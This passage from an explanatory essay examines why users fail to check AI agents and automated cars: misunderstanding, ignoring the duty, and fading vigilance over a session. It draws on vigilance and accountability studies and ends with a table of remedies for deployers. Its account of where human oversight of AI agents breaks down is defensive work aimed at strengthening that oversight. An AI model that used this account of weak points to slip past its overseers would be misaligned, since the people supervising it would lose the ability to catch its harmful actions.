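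Mitchell and colleagues warn that all this is workplace surveillance that an employer could reuse to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy any measure that becomes a target. If a company rewards opening the list of changes, its programmers will open it whether or not they read it, just as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned to nudge the wheel.

### Three different failures

Logs alone can't show why a user didn't check, but combining the questions with the task narrows it down.

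A user who **did not understand** gives wrong answers about what they may do or who is checking. A user who **understood and ignored the duty** answers correctly and then doesn't open the list of changes. A user who **could not keep watch** answers correctly, checks well at first, and misses more as the session goes on.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz studied the second failure in six experiments with 1,370 people. In one, participants reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop, two of which contradicted facts they had been given, such as the opening hours. Some had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were responsible only for basic verification, and no manager would review their decisions. People who felt less accountable said they were more willing to neglect checks, and those who said this were more likely to accept the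 false posts. The analysis relied partly on how accountable people felt, so careless people may have felt less accountable to begin with. In another experiment, complacency led to fewer errors when people were accountable for the result than when they were accountable for following the process.

### How long people can keep watch

The third failure has been known the longest: in 1948 Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a display for occasional signals detected fewer of them as time passed, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review, *The vigilance decrement*, reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, but a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline.

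Similar declines appear in many settings. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which even highly trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within ten minutes.

People who supervise automated cars also get worse at it over time. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and found the monitoring demanding and stressful. In a later simulator study of 60 drivers, described in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), accuracy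 was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes and fell by between 7 and 21 percent over 40 minutes. Participants in both studies may have lost focus more easily because their lives were not at risk. But a meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, also found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when partial automation was on.

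Detection may fall because people get worse at telling a hazard from a harmless event, want more evidence before responding, or have stopped looking. Klein and Feltmate point out that the last is hard to distinguish from a combination of the other two. In an invented example, a user flags 80% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, which gives 2.12 for the standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), and 0.22 for the cut-off *c* described earlier. If the user looks away for a quarter of the session, the rates fall to 60% and 7.5%, d′ falls to 1.69 and *c* rises to 0.59. The user appears to have become less perceptive and more reluctant to object, but has only stopped looking for part of the time. To tell these causes apart, a deployer needs to record whether the relevant screen was open and, in a car, where the driver was looking.

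There is less evidence about watching AI agents for long periods. The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session may reflect fading vigilance as well as approval fatigue. Dissanayake's programmers improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, but they saw their results between rounds. The improvement fits Mackworth's finding about feedback, though practice could also explain it. The tasks were too short to show what happens in the third hour. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also erodes the skills needed to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't measure how fast this happens with agents.

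### Choosing the remedy

The deployer should write down which results will trigger each remedy before it sees any, or it will be tempted to explain bad results away. The thresholds below are examples, and riskier products need stricter ones.

| Failure | Remedy | Trigger | Who has to see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users did not understand | Reword the notice and test it again | The notice group's rate of wrong beliefs could be more than 5 points above the old-prompt group's, judging by the top of the interval | The people who wrote the notice, and whoever can delay the release |
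| Users understood but ignored the duty | Enforce it | More than one in five users who answered correctly skip the check | The product team, and employers as group totals |
| Users miss errors in one serious kind of action | Restore prompts for that action | The old-prompt group catches clearly more of them | The team that sets permissions |
| Users can't keep watch, or look and still miss too much | Stop relying on the user as the safeguard | Detection falls during a session, or stays below what the stakes require | Senior management, and the regulator where there is one |

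With 200 users per group, the interval is so wide that the first trigger will nearly always go off. That is reasonable for a product that can do serious harm, because a small test can't show that the notice is good enough.

Rewording helps only with the first failure, since the other users already know their duty.

To enforce the duty, a coding agent could refuse to merge until the user has opened the list of changes, and a car can lock out a driver who keeps looking away. Le and Kunz's results suggest holding people accountable for the outcome as well as the procedure. But enforcement gets harder as the system improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example (not their model), suppose each check takes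 a minute and a worker is rewarded only for errors found. The reward for each error must be worth at least 20 minutes' pay if one item in 20 is wrong, and nearly 17 hours' pay if one in 1,000 is wrong.

Restoring a prompt makes sense only if people with the prompt caught more errors than people without it. If they clicked through it as Anthropic's testers did, restoring it would annoy users without protecting them.

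To decide whether to stop relying on users, the deployer can calculate how much they would have to catch. Suppose an automatic reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, and users catch 40% of those misses. About 10% of harmful actions then get through. If the deployer can tolerate only 5%, users would have to catch about 70% of the misses. If the test shows that even attentive users catch only 40%, no notice will be enough. The deployer can instead improve the reviewer, confine the agent to work that users can undo, or have a second person review serious changes. For a driving system, the deployer can limit where and for how long it operates.

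Users should see their own results, because feedback is one of the few things known to help. Employers need only group totals, which let them fix a bad process without punishing people for being tired. The deployer should publish the overall results, including the bad ones. Nobody whose bonus depends on fewer interruptions should decide whether the reduced prompts stay.
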